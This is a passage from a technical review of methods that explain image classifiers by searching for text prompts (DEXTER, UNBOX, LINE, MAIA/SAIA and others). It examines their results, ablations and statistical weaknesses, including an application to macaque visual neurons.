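*DEXTER* adds that protection with BERT, a language model that its developers trained to fill in hidden words. The search gives BERT a sentence with blanks, usually "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___ and ___ and ___ and ___". Left alone, BERT would fill them with whatever is common in ordinary text. So Carnemolla and colleagues put one adjustable vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence to steer BERT's choices. BERT, the generator and the classifier all stay fixed, and that vector is the only thing that changes. One step works like this:

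1. BERT reads the vector and the sentence. For each blank, it computes a score for each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary.
2. Gumbel-softmax, at a temperature of 1, turns the scores into one chosen token per blank.
3. A matrix of zeros and ones translates BERT's tokens into CLIP's, because the two vocabularies overlap only in part. Each row stands for a BERT token and has a single 1 in the column of the matching CLIP token.
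4. CLIP encodes the completed sentence, Stable Diffusion draws one picture, and the classifier scores it.
5. The gradient of the loss flows back through the whole chain, including the matrix and BERT, to the adjustable vector.

If a BERT token has no match in CLIP's vocabulary, its row contains only zeros, so CLIP receives a vector of zeros in place of a word. This should produce a bad picture and a high loss, so the search tends to move away from such tokens.

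BERT also makes the search smaller. Choosing words freely for six blanks would mean adjusting six lists of 49,408 numbers, whereas *DEXTER* adjusts 768 numbers in total. But words that BERT would hardly ever put in the sentence are harder to reach, even if the classifier responds to them.

Carnemolla and colleagues found that steering with more than one vector did not help. On eight classes, the average activation score was 88% with one vector, 60% with three, 74% with five and 45% with ten. They think the extra vectors dilute the classifier's already weak signal.

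### A target word for each blank

In early experiments, the gradient that reached the adjustable vector was so small that the search was slow or failed to converge. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second loss whose gradient takes a much shorter path, through BERT alone. For each blank, the program stores the best word so far, called a pseudo-label, and treats it as the correct answer. If BERT gives that word probability $s$, the second loss is $-\log s$, which pushes BERT toward choosing that word again.

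It is hard to tell which word is best when each step makes only one picture, because one lucky picture could promote a useless word. So the program keeps a history of losses for every word that has appeared in a blank, and a word becomes the new pseudo-label only if its mean loss is lower than a reference loss. This invented run for "dog sled" has one blank and uses the same lucky bench as before.

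| Step | Word drawn | Probability of "dog sled" | Loss | Word's mean loss | Reference loss before the step | Pseudo-label after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | table | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | infinite | table |
| 2 | bench | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.30 | table |
| 3 | snow | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.30 | snow |
| 4 | bench | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.51 | 1.20 | snow |
| 5 | husky | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.20 | husky |

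At step 4 the picture of a bench happens to look like a sled. Averaging this result with the bad one from step 2 keeps "bench" from becoming the pseudo-label. Without the history, "bench" would become the pseudo-label with a reference loss of 0.02, and a later word would need a probability above 98% to replace it. If BERT then gives "husky" a probability of 0.2 for the blank, the second loss is $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$, and the next step raises that probability.

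The rule doesn't guard against a lucky first picture. When a word first appears, its mean loss is the loss of a single picture. If the lucky picture of a bench had come first, "bench" would have become the pseudo-label immediately, and under the rule as described, the reference loss never goes back up.

When the prompt has several blanks, it is also hard to tell which word lowered the loss. If the target is a single class, every blank gets the same loss from a picture, so a filler word in the fourth blank gets as much credit as "husky" in the first. The search can separate them only by averaging over many pictures. When the search targets several units at once, Carnemolla and colleagues can assign different units to different blanks, which ties each word to its own part of the network.

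The recorded searches moved toward sensible words. For the class "patio", the pseudo-label began as "head" and passed through "book", "man", "tree", "window", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" before it reached "patio". The search worked well, but the resulting explanation is uninformative, since it means only that the classifier recognizes pictures of patios.

### How well the prompts scored

Carnemolla and colleagues compared the prompts by their activation scores on the robust ResNet-50 classifier. They used the same 30 classes on which DiffExplainer's captions did poorly. Half of these classes had only spurious units in the top five, and the other half had only core units. The table gives the average scores in percent.

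| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A picture of a" and the class name | 43.06 | 86.40 | 64.73 |
| A description written by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 | 59.87 |
| *DEXTER*'s words | 63.00 | 87.86 | 75.43 |

Nearly all of *DEXTER*'s advantage over the class name comes from the spurious classes, where it gains 20 points, compared with 1.5 points for the core classes. This is consistent with the classifier relying on context in the spurious classes and the search finding words for that context.

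The class name is sometimes a poor standard, however. For "puck", "howler monkey" and "balance beam", the classifier put none of the 100 pictures made from the class name in the right class. The classifier may need to see an ice rink to recognize a puck, or the generator may draw pucks badly. Similarly, "a picture of a space bar", which scored 6%, may well have produced bars in outer space. If the generator is the problem, a better prompt corrects its pictures and reveals nothing about the classifier's bias. Nine of the 30 class names already scored 100%, which left the search no room to improve.

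The scores behind these averages also varied widely between classes. Among the spurious classes, the standard deviation was 39 points for the class name and 31 for *DEXTER*. If the two sets of scores came from different classes, the 20-point gap would have a standard error of about 13 points, too large to rule out chance. Both prompts were tested on the same classes, so comparing them class by class would be more sensitive, but that requires the individual scores.

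Carnemolla and colleagues give these scores for eight randomly chosen classes. To check that the generator's noise had little effect, they made three sets of 100 pictures from each of *DEXTER*'s final prompts. The scores varied little between sets, with a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points. The table shows the average scores next to the class-name scores from elsewhere in the paper.

| Class | Top five units | Class name | *DEXTER* |
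|---|---|---|---|
| Miniskirt | Spurious | 19 | 97 |
| Ski | Spurious | 56 | 79 |
| Patio | Spurious | 100 | 100 |
| Volleyball | Spurious | 66 | 55 |
| Library | Core | 76 | 96 |
| Cowboy boot | Core | 83 | 87 |
| Lion | Core | 100 | 100 |
| Cello | Core | 100 | 96 |

"Miniskirt" alone accounts for most of the gain among these four spurious classes. For "volleyball", the search returned a prompt that scored 11 points below the class name. A full search should have found the class name or a better prompt, so this one stopped early or got stuck. Repeating the search from several starting points would show how often that happens. The check with three sets of pictures can't show this, because it repeats only the image generation.

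### What the second loss contributes

Carnemolla and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each one mattered. The table again gives average activation scores in percent.

| Version | Spurious classes | Core classes | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blank, classifier's loss only | 11.13 | 36.33 | 23.73 |
| One blank, with pseudo-labels | 34.00 | 53.86 | 43.93 |
| Six blanks, classifier's loss only | 15.53 | 8.13 | 11.83 |
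| Six blanks, with pseudo-labels | 63.00 | 87.86 | 75.43 |

Six blanks do worse than one when the search uses only the classifier's loss, because more blanks allow more possible sentences and the gradient is too weak to guide the search among them. With pseudo-labels, six blanks do far better than one, presumably because the generator can combine several cues in one picture.

The size of the second loss's effect, from 12% to 75%, suggests that the method relies heavily on the pseudo-labels, which depend on the value of the classifier's loss for each picture but not on its gradient. BERT proposes words, the classifier scores the pictures, and the program steers BERT back toward the words that have scored best. This part of the method could run on the scores alone. The ablation doesn't test the pseudo-labels without the classifier's gradient, so it is unclear how much the gradient contributes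 to the full method.

Even with pseudo-labels, the one-blank version scores 44%, against 65% for the class name. The gap is larger for the core classes, at 54% against 86%, even though one blank could hold many of their names, such as "lion", "tiger" and "cello". So the one-word search often misses a better word.

### Words for single units

That weakness matters because Carnemolla and colleagues use the one-blank version for hidden units. They ran it for 2,000 steps on the top five penultimate units for each of the 30 classes, again in the robust ResNet-50. They define the loss for a hidden unit as the negative of its response, without the class term that DiffExplainer added, so the pictures do not have to belong to the class.

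Carnemolla and colleagues' main example is "dog sled". None of the pictures or descriptions for the five units centers on a sled, which agrees with the human labels. They judge that the pictures match the highlighted regions of real photographs better than DiffExplainer's do, and they think the text keeps the pictures recognizable.

But a picture that people recognize more easily doesn't necessarily make the unit respond more strongly. With one blank, *DEXTER* can only generate pictures from "a picture of a" followed by a single word. If a unit responds to a fine texture that has no name, the search will still return a word, because every blank must hold one. The evidence for the unit descriptions consists of example pictures and the online workers' comparison with DiffExplainer. Comparing the unit's average response to pictures from the two methods would show whether requiring a word lowers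 activation.

For other classifiers, the group chooses the five units with the largest weights connecting them to the class. This ranking is rougher than the one in *Salient ImageNet*, which uses each unit's average contribution on real images. But it needs no photographs, so the whole procedure can run on a classifier whose training data is unavailable.

### What a search costs

At ten minutes per class, searching for all 1,000 ImageNet classes one after another would take about a week on the group's three H100 processors. A separate search for each of the 2,048 penultimate units would take about two weeks at that speed. Producing 100 pictures and a written report on a class, which involves no backpropagation through the generator, takes about 15 seconds. Carnemolla and colleagues present *DEXTER* as a tool for occasional audits, which suits these times. The audit also needs the classifier's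 weights, which companies that sell access to a classifier rarely share.

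## Can a language model do the search without gradients?

The pseudo-labels in *DEXTER* seemed to contribute most to the results, and they depend only on how well each picture scores. *UNBOX* uses no gradients. A language model writes a sentence, a generator turns it into a picture, the classifier returns the probability of the target class, and the language model revises the sentence. The search doesn't need the classifier's weights or its training photographs.

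A language model avoids the gibberish that Maus and colleagues' gradient-free search returned, but a single probability for each picture is little help in deciding how to change the prompt. *UNBOX* therefore turns each probability into short written advice. The idea comes from TextGrad, a 2024 method that uses a language model's criticism in place of a gradient.

### One step of the search

Each search starts from the prompt "a picture of a random object", and the language model is never given the name of the class. One step works like this:

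1. FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of the Flux generator, draws one picture from the current prompt.
2. The classifier returns the probability $s_t$ that it gives the target class.
3. The program compares $s_t$ with a moving average of the earlier probabilities. The difference is the trend.
4. The program computes how far $s_t$ falls short of 0.01. This is the intensity.
5. It looks up a set phrase for the trend and another for the intensity, and joins them.
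6. A language model, the feedback agent, reads the prompt and the phrases and suggests edits.
7. A second agent, the updater, applies the edits and returns a new prompt of at most 20 words.

Both agents run on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The trend is

$$T_t = s_t - \bar{s}_{t-1}, \qquad \bar{s}_{t-1} = \alpha s_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{s}_{t-2},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the average forgets old scores. The trend counts as "up" above 0.0001, "down" below −0.0001 and "flat" in between. The intensity is

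$$I_t = \max(0,\; 0.01 - s_t).$$

The program labels the probability "strong", "moderate" or "micro" to indicate how large the agents' next change should be. It uses "strong" when the probability is below 0.001, the value a completely undecided classifier would give each of 1,000 classes.

This invented run for "dog sled" uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and treats any probability of 0.01 or more as "micro".

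| Step | Prompt | Probability | Average before the step | Trend | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a picture of a random object | 0.0004 | none | none | 0.0096, strong |
| 2 | a red bicycle in a field | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | −0.0001, flat | 0.0097, strong |
| 3 | a brown dog in a park | 0.0030 | 0.00035 | +0.0027, up | 0.0070, moderate |
| 4 | a husky running in snow | 0.60 | 0.0017 | +0.60, up | 0, micro |
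| 5 | a husky running in deep snow | 0.45 | 0.30 | +0.15, up | 0, micro |
| 6 | two huskies in deep snow | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.03, down | 0, micro |

After step 3, the feedback agent reads that it is "on the right track" but should make more adjustments. After step 4, the advice is to "keep going in the direction with micro adjustments". Step 5 has a lower probability than step 4 but still counts as progress, because the average includes the early failures.

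The example also shows two weaknesses of the signal. From step 4 onward the intensity is zero, so the agents get the same request for small changes whether the probability is 0.02 or 0.9. Each prompt also gets only one picture, and two pictures from the same prompt can easily differ by 0.05 in probability, which is 500 times the tolerance for "flat". Once a prompt works, much of what the agents read as progress or decline may be noise.

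The opposite problem occurs at the start, when improvements can be too small for the program to report. The classifier might assign "dog sled" a probability of 0.000001 for a picture of a chair and 0.00005 for a picture of a cat. The second probability is 50 times higher, but the program reports both as flat. Until some prompt raises the probability by more than 0.0001, the search amounts to guessing subjects. The feedback agent is instructed to switch to a different subject, setting or action if nothing has improved for three steps. Which subjects it tries, and in what order, depends on the language model.

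The search stops when the classifier assigns ten pictures in a row to the target class, or after 1,000 steps. Requiring ten in a row makes up for some of the noise. If each picture had a 50% chance of being assigned to the class, ten given pictures would all be assigned to it about 0.1% of the time, compared with 35% if the chance were 90%. A search that stops before 1,000 steps has therefore probably found a region of prompts that reliably produces pictures the classifier assigns to the target class.

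### Why the search needs a memory

Carnemolla and colleagues found that the search was brittle with only the trend and intensity phrases. The agents discarded promising ideas, overwrote useful edits and went back and forth between the same prompts. This is understandable, since each prompt holds only 20 words, so a rewrite that adds a sled may delete the huskies.

So the program keeps three records and shows them to the feedback agent. The first holds every prompt that reached a probability of at least 0.01. The second holds the last ten prompts and the criticism each received, which discourages the agent from proposing something it has just rejected. The third lists the five best single words. To find them, the program splits each successful prompt into words, drops words such as "the" and "of", and generates an image from each remaining word alone. In the invented run, "husky" might score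 0.30 by itself, "snow" 0.02 and "running" 0.0002.

The word list is also the final result. *UNBOX* searches over sentences but returns up to five words, ranked by how strongly each one activates the class alone, which favors cues that work by themselves. If a classifier needed both a dog and snow to predict "dog sled", each word might score poorly alone even though a sentence containing both would score well. Each word's rank also depends on a single picture, so a word can enter the list by luck. *DEXTER*'s running average over earlier pictures partly protected against this.

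Carnemolla and colleagues tested the parts of the method on ten classes. They compared the words with the class label, with keywords from captions of the training photographs, and with validation photographs of the class, which were not used in training.

| Version | Class label | Training captions | Validation photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Trend and intensity | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
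| Trend, intensity, and memory of best prompts and words | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The memory made by far the largest difference. Carnemolla and colleagues did not test memory without intensity, so it is unclear whether the intensity phrases still matter once the memory is included. The full method did much better on these ten classes than on the 30 classes of the main comparison, so the ten were probably easier than average.

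### How well the words match the class

The main comparison uses the 30 ImageNet classes from the *DEXTER* experiments and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. For each class, the team joined the five words into one text and compared the text's encoding with the encodings of the class labels.

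They compared *UNBOX* with *DEXTER* and with two methods that start from photographs. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to score how well each word in a fixed list matches each photograph, then labels a unit with the word whose scores best follow the unit's responses. WWW also labels units from a fixed list. For both, the five words were the labels of the class unit and of four units in the penultimate layer.

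| Method | What it needs | Label, ResNet-50 | Label, ViT | Captions, ResNet-50 | Captions, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Weights and photographs | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| WWW | Weights and photographs | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| *DEXTER* | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| *UNBOX* | Output probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Random words | Nothing | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

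Carnemolla and colleagues describe these numbers as similarities, but they seem to be fractions of the 30 classes. Random words score 0.03, about one in 30, and all the values for CLIP-Dissect and WWW are multiples of one thirtieth. A score of 0.77 thus seems to mean that the words came closest to the right label for 23 of the 30 classes.

On that reading, *UNBOX* found words closest to the right label for about 19 classes on ResNet-50, against 18 for WWW. That is no real difference, especially as *UNBOX*'s result varied by about three classes between runs. On the vision transformer, *UNBOX* found such words for about 15 classes and CLIP-Dissect for only eight.

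The "captions" columns instead use a reference made from a model's captions of 100 training photographs per class, keeping the five most frequent informative words. *UNBOX* again came second on ResNet-50 and first on the vision transformer, although it had no access to photographs.

*UNBOX* did less well in the test that matched words against validation photographs. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.56, against 0.85 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.66 for WWW and 0.42 for *DEXTER*. On the vision transformer, WWW led with 0.63 and *UNBOX* scored 0.43. CLIP-Dissect and WWW had an advantage because they had used the same photographs to choose their words.

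*UNBOX*'s lead over *DEXTER* does not show that searching without gradients works better. *DEXTER* generates images with an older version of Stable Diffusion and *UNBOX* with Flux, so the better words may come from a better generator. *UNBOX* also uses a far larger language model, writes free-form sentences instead of filling in a template, and takes much longer. Giving both searches the same generator would remove the most important of these differences.

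### A faithful answer can look like a failed search

More seriously, the similarity scores don't distinguish a search that found what the classifier responds to most strongly from one that stopped too early. If a search returns flowers for the class "bee", as DiffExplainer did, the result counts as a miss in either case because it doesn't match the label.

Carnemolla and colleagues make part of this point when they conclude that a low score may reflect a biased classifier. On the vision transformer, the class "space bar" responded to typing scenes whether or not the key was visible, so words about typing describe the classifier accurately even though they differ from the label. But if a high score counts as success and a low score can still count as a discovery, the measure can't do much to tell a good method from a bad one.

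The comparison with training captions doesn't solve this, because it shows which things appear in the photographs, not which ones the classifier uses. Activation scores would help more, because they show whether the words score higher than the class name. Carnemolla and colleagues report none for *UNBOX*, but they test its words by retraining classifiers on two datasets with known biases, Waterbirds and CelebA.

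### What it costs

Each step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 processors, one for the pictures and one for the language model. A full 1,000-step search takes a little over four hours per class, about 25 times as long as *DEXTER*. At that rate, the 30 classes would take five days and all of ImageNet almost six months. Searches that stop early take less time. If the classifier is a paid service, the bill stays modest because each step needs one query, plus one for each word the program tests alone.

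### Starting from photographs

A researcher studying hidden units has the network and can measure a unit's response to any picture. The researcher usually has photographs too, so the language model can start from those that produce the strongest response instead of guessing a subject from nothing.

Bai, Iyer and colleagues built an early version of this approach, Describe-and-Dissect, from existing models in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024). They collected the photographs and cropped regions that most activated a unit, and an image-to-text model captioned them. GPT-3.5 Turbo then condensed the captions into five candidate descriptions. Stable Diffusion generated ten pictures for each candidate, and the researchers ranked all 50 by the unit's response. They chose the description whose pictures best combined high ranks with resemblance to the original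 photographs.

The generated pictures help to separate things that always occur together in the photographs, such as boats and water.

Online workers rated descriptions of 1,000 hidden units in two networks from 1 to 5, comparing each description with the ten photographs that activated the unit most strongly. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15 and the next best method, CLIP-Dissect, averaged 3.67. Workers also chose Describe-and-Dissect's description as the best of four about half the time. But most of this quality came from the captions. In a smaller test, the average rating was 3.84 when the team took the first candidate and 3.97 when they used generated pictures to choose among the five. In the layer nearest the input, using the pictures to choose made no difference.

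The photographs also limit what such a method can find. Bai and colleagues labeled the units of a network that classifies satellite images, using both satellite images and ordinary photographs. The most common label was "fishing", given to 42% of the units in one layer, but removing all those units left accuracy unchanged at 95.26%. They conclude that the units are irrelevant to the task. A likely explanation is that the units hardly respond to satellite images, and that the label describes ordinary photographs that the network would never process in use.

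### Scoring a description with generated pictures

When people rate a description against the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, they test it only against the extreme end of what the unit responds to. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) proposed an automatic test instead. A generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, produces pictures from the description, and the test compares the unit's responses to these pictures with its responses to a control set of ordinary photographs.

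It uses two measures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control photograph, so 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. MAD is the average response to the generated pictures minus the average response to the control photographs, divided by the standard deviation of the control responses. Suppose the responses are 5 and 3 for the generated pictures and 1, 2 and 4 for the control photographs. The generated picture has the higher response in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The averages are 4 and 2.33 and the standard deviation is 1.53, so the MAD is 1.09.

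Kopf and colleagues checked the test on class units, whose meaning is known. For four ImageNet classifiers, the true class names reached AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, while randomly chosen class names reached 0.44 to 0.49. The class units responded slightly more to generated pictures than to photographs of the same class, but the two sets of responses overlapped strongly.

Kopf and colleagues then scored three earlier methods for labeling hidden units. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which chooses among a dataset's labels, mostly did well. MILAN, a captioning network trained on human descriptions of units, stayed close to chance, with AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65. Some of its descriptions were as vague as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which a generator cannot draw properly. A low score may mean that the description is wrong or that the generator can't draw it, though Kopf and colleagues regard vagueness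 as a fault of the description. All the methods scored lower in layers closer to the input, where units tend to respond to simpler patterns.

The test also gives high scores to descriptions that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of poodles will activate it more than most photographs, so "poodle" can get a near-perfect AUC. Prompt search chooses the description whose generated pictures activate the unit most, so it comes close to optimizing the test directly.

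### A loop for hidden units

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) combines the photographs with a search loop. The group works in Warsaw, so its results are independent of the Catania papers. The method needs the unit's response to a picture, but not its gradients or weights.

It first measures the unit's average response to 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The scoreboard starts with the five best class names and five random ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words. Stable Diffusion XL draws five pictures of it, and their average response becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model tries to summarize the three best concepts in one broader term. The program adds that term to the scoreboard and returns the concept with the highest score. The search needs about 100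 pictures per unit, compared with up to 1,000 steps per class in *UNBOX*.

For one unit, the starting list included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. On average, though, the language model invented the winning label for only 25% of the units. For the rest, a class name from the starting list was still the best after ten rounds. The result thus depends heavily on the photographs, and the loop can fail if they produce a poor starting list. For a unit that responds to graduation dress, none of the starting class names was related, and the search never found the concept.

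On *CoSy*, *LINE* reached an average AUC of 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. Part of this lead arises because Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the dataset's class names from CLIP-Dissect's word list. With those names included, Kopf and colleagues had measured 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect on the ResNet-50 layer where *LINE* scored 0.97. The two tests used different random units, but the gap on ResNet-50 is probably small. On the vision transformer, *LINE* scored 0.94, well above the 0.74 to 0.89 that CLIP-Dissect and INVERT reached in either test.

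*LINE* and *CoSy* also use the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched *LINE* to a Flux model, its *CoSy* scores dropped but stayed above those of the other methods. They therefore added a test that uses no generated pictures. In this test, a separate model predicts the unit's response to photographs from the description alone. *LINE* came first overall, and the Flux version did equally well. But all the correlations between predicted and actual responses were weak, about 0.05 for *LINE* and 0.04 for Describe-and-Dissect.

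They also compared how strongly pictures from *LINE* and the two Catania methods activate hidden units of the robust ResNet-50, a comparison the *DEXTER* experiments lacked. *LINE*'s pictures activated the units more than *DEXTER*'s on average, but often less than DiffExplainer's. This ordering fits the idea that having to use words lowers activation somewhat. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute DiffExplainer's higher values to artifacts that mean nothing to a person. *LINE* also benefits from a newer generator, which it can use freely because nothing has to be differentiable, so its lead over *DEXTER*, like that of *UNBOX*, has more than one possible cause.

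For some units, the team edited photographs to remove only the named object. Removing the volcano or the steam train reduced the responses of two units almost to zero. This is stronger evidence than a high response to generated pictures, because it shows that the rest of the scene was not enough to produce the response. In other cases, the editing left the object in place or added artifacts, so the result was hard to interpret.

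### Agents that design their own experiments

*LINE* allows the language model only one kind of experiment, whereas MAIA, an agent that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 2024, can choose among several. It writes short programs that retrieve the photographs that a unit responds to most, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response. It then uses the results to decide what to try next. In the version that *AnyBottle* (2026) uses, the agent runs one to three prompts or edits at a time and has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

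Such an agent could replace the object in a photograph and keep the background, which neither *UNBOX* nor *LINE* can do during its search. But its performance depends heavily on the language model. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that in a rerun with GPT-4o, about 10 ResNet units and 20 vision transformer units got no description on the first attempt. Three open-weight models worked poorly as the agent because they failed to write working code, lost track of the pictures and accepted only one picture at a time. *AnyBottle* does run the agent on local models, with shorter instructions.

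*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes SAIA, a successor to MAIA that adds a check on its own conclusions. SAIA can be applied to any model that scores pictures for a target, such as "teddy bear" or "pedestrian". Once it has a hypothesis, a separate copy of the language model writes two sets of prompts that describe the target object, only one of which includes the suspected attribute. A generator draws the pictures and the model under study scores them. If the two sets' average scores are too close, SAIA examines the discrepancies and begins a new round of experiments. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

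Applied to "dog sled", this check would compare dog sleds in snow with dog sleds on sand. If both scored 0.9, the hypothesis that the classifier needs snow would fail, even though a search for the highest score might well have ended with a prompt that mentions snow. *UNBOX* does not test whether the class still activates without the words its search found.

Li and colleagues measured SAIA's accuracy on 130 models they had built with known flaws of 18 types. Each model combines an object detector with an attribute detector and lowers the object's score if the attribute is missing. One, for example, gives birds a lower score when they are away from a beach. SAIA's descriptions improved with more rounds of checking. On existing models, SAIA found that CLIP's image encoder uses classroom backgrounds to recognize teachers and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

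### Describing neurons in a monkey's brain

The same procedure can describe a biological neuron if a model can predict the neuron's response to a picture. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used such models to study 438 neurons in macaque V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, and 205 in V4, an intermediate visual area.

The models, called digital twins, consist of an image network with a small added part for each neuron, fitted to recordings made while the monkeys looked at photographs. The team kept only neurons whose predicted and recorded responses to new photographs correlated above 0.4, which left 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 and 52% in V4. The results don't cover the rest, which may be harder to describe.

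For each neuron, the study went through these steps:

1. The digital twin predicted the response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the team selected the 15 strongest. For neurons with enough background activity to suppress, they also selected the 15 weakest.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote a detailed caption for each photograph, with colors, textures and positions but as little interpretation as possible.
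3. The same model read the captions and wrote a hypothesis about what activates or suppresses the neuron. For one V4 neuron, the hypothesis was an eye-like shape with high contrast.
4. From the hypothesis, it wrote 15 new picture descriptions that kept the essential features and varied everything else.
5. Imagen 4, Google's text-to-image model, drew them.
6. The program rotated, shifted and rescaled each picture slightly, and kept the version with the highest response from the digital twin, or the lowest for suppression.

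Step 2 uses captions because current models are poor at comparing many pictures at once but good at finding what many texts have in common. To check how much the captions lose, Lad and colleagues had Imagen redraw photographs from their captions alone. The new pictures resembled the originals much more than they resembled random photographs. Step 6 is necessary because a description rarely specifies where in the picture a feature should be or at what angle. Many V1 neurons respond only to edges at a particular angle, so the program tries all rotations.

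The table shows the share of neurons whose response to their best generated picture reached the extreme end of their responses to natural photographs. The comparison column gives the result for random photographs, which were also rotated, shifted and rescaled.

| Area | Criterion | Generated from the hypothesis | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
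| V4 | Above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | Below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | Below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The comparison may overstate how good the hypotheses are. By definition, 5% of natural photographs lie above the 95th percentile, so the best of 15 random photographs would exceed it for $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54%, of neurons. The reported 8.8% therefore can't be the best of 15. If the hypotheses got 15 attempts, the random photographs should have had 15 too. This objection is weaker at the 99th percentile, which the best of 15 random photographs would exceed for only 14% of neurons before any rotation, while the generated pictures did so for more than 80%.

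The result for suppression in V1 may be weak because many different things can suppress a V1 neuron, and a single description covers only some of them. Words may also be too coarse to specify exact angles and fine stripes, or the generator may draw them imprecisely. Lad and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart with their experiments.

They also tested whether neurons that behave alike get similar descriptions. They computed how similar each pair of neurons was, once from the neurons' responses and once from the text of the hypotheses about them, and correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlation was 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. When they replaced the text with the digital twins' responses to the generated pictures, it rose to 0.49 in V4 but only to 0.25 in V1.

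No monkey saw the generated pictures; the digital twin predicted all the responses. The twin for V4 is built on a ResNet-50, the photographs came from ImageNet, and Gemini and Imagen were trained on much the same kinds of pictures. Lad and colleagues warn that agreement among these models could make the hypotheses look better than they are. The random photographs did far worse on the same digital twin, so this agreement can't explain the whole result, but the comparison doesn't show whether the descriptions would hold for other kinds of pictures.

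This procedure has similar ingredients to the one in *UNBOX* but works differently. Lad and colleagues give their language model descriptions of the strongest photographs, and it writes one hypothesis, which they test on generated pictures but do not revise. In *UNBOX*, the language model starts from a random object and gets information only from the generated pictures. Starting from photographs avoids the long phase in which every guess scores close to zero. But the hypothesis can then contain only what the photographs show, and if they all share an irrelevant feature, a single pass gives the model no chance to discard it. A search without data can in principle find something that no photograph in the collection contains, provided that the language model proposes it and the generator can draw it.

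## Do the words name biases the classifier really has?

A word that raises a class score may name a bias, a reasonable cue, or something the generator tends to draw anyway. To tell these apart, researchers need classifiers whose biases are already known from other evidence. The Catania group tested its methods on the hand-labeled units of *Salient ImageNet*, on two datasets with a well-known misleading cue, and on age classifiers it had deliberately biased.

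### Core or spurious, by counting pixels

*Salient ImageNet* needed five human judgments to label each unit core or spurious. Pennisi and colleagues tried to reproduce those labels automatically with DiffExplainer's pixel rule, which checks whether the average share of the picture filled by the class's object is above a threshold. With a threshold of 20%, for example, a unit whose ten images show a marmot filling 35% of the picture on average counts as core, and a unit whose images show rocks, with a marmot filling only 3%, counts as spurious.

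The test used 90 classes, 15 for each possible number of spurious units among the top five, from none to all. When the five units were all core or all spurious, the rule agreed with the human labels more than 80% of the time for animals and other animate classes, and agreement was also high for inanimate objects. For the 60 classes with both core and spurious units, agreement dropped to about 50%.

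DiffExplainer did work on some mixed classes. For "marmot", people labeled two units as spurious and three as core. Heatmaps for the two spurious units highlight rocky ground, and DiffExplainer's images for them show rocks. Its images for the three core units show marmots.

Pennisi and colleagues blame the disagreement on the human labels, because they think ambiguous heatmaps and altered photographs misled the workers. One point in favor of this explanation is that labeling mistakes would collect in the mixed classes. If workers mislabeled 10% of units at random, a class with five core units would keep all five correct labels only 59% of the time and would otherwise land among the mixed classes.

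But the workers would have to make mistakes very often to explain the 50% agreement. Suppose the pixel rule is right for 80% of units and its errors are unrelated to the workers' errors. If $e$ is the share of wrong human labels, the rule and the workers agree on $0.8(1-e) + 0.2e$ of the units. This equals 50% only if $e$ is 0.5, so the human labels in mixed classes would have to be no more accurate than random guesses.

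A less favorable explanation is that the rule detects something about the class and little about the unit. Half of the units in the 60 mixed classes are spurious, so a coin toss would also agree with 50% of the labels. A rule that gave all five units of a class the same label could do very well on the uniform classes and still score about 50% on the mixed ones. The class term in DiffExplainer's search could cause this by putting a marmot in the pictures for all five units. Comparing the object's share across the five units of each class would be an easy check, since the share should differ clearly between units of a mixed class if the rule detects something about the unit.

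The rule also depends on the size of the object. A unit that responds to padlocks would count as spurious if the generator drew a small padlock on a large door.

### Birds on the wrong background

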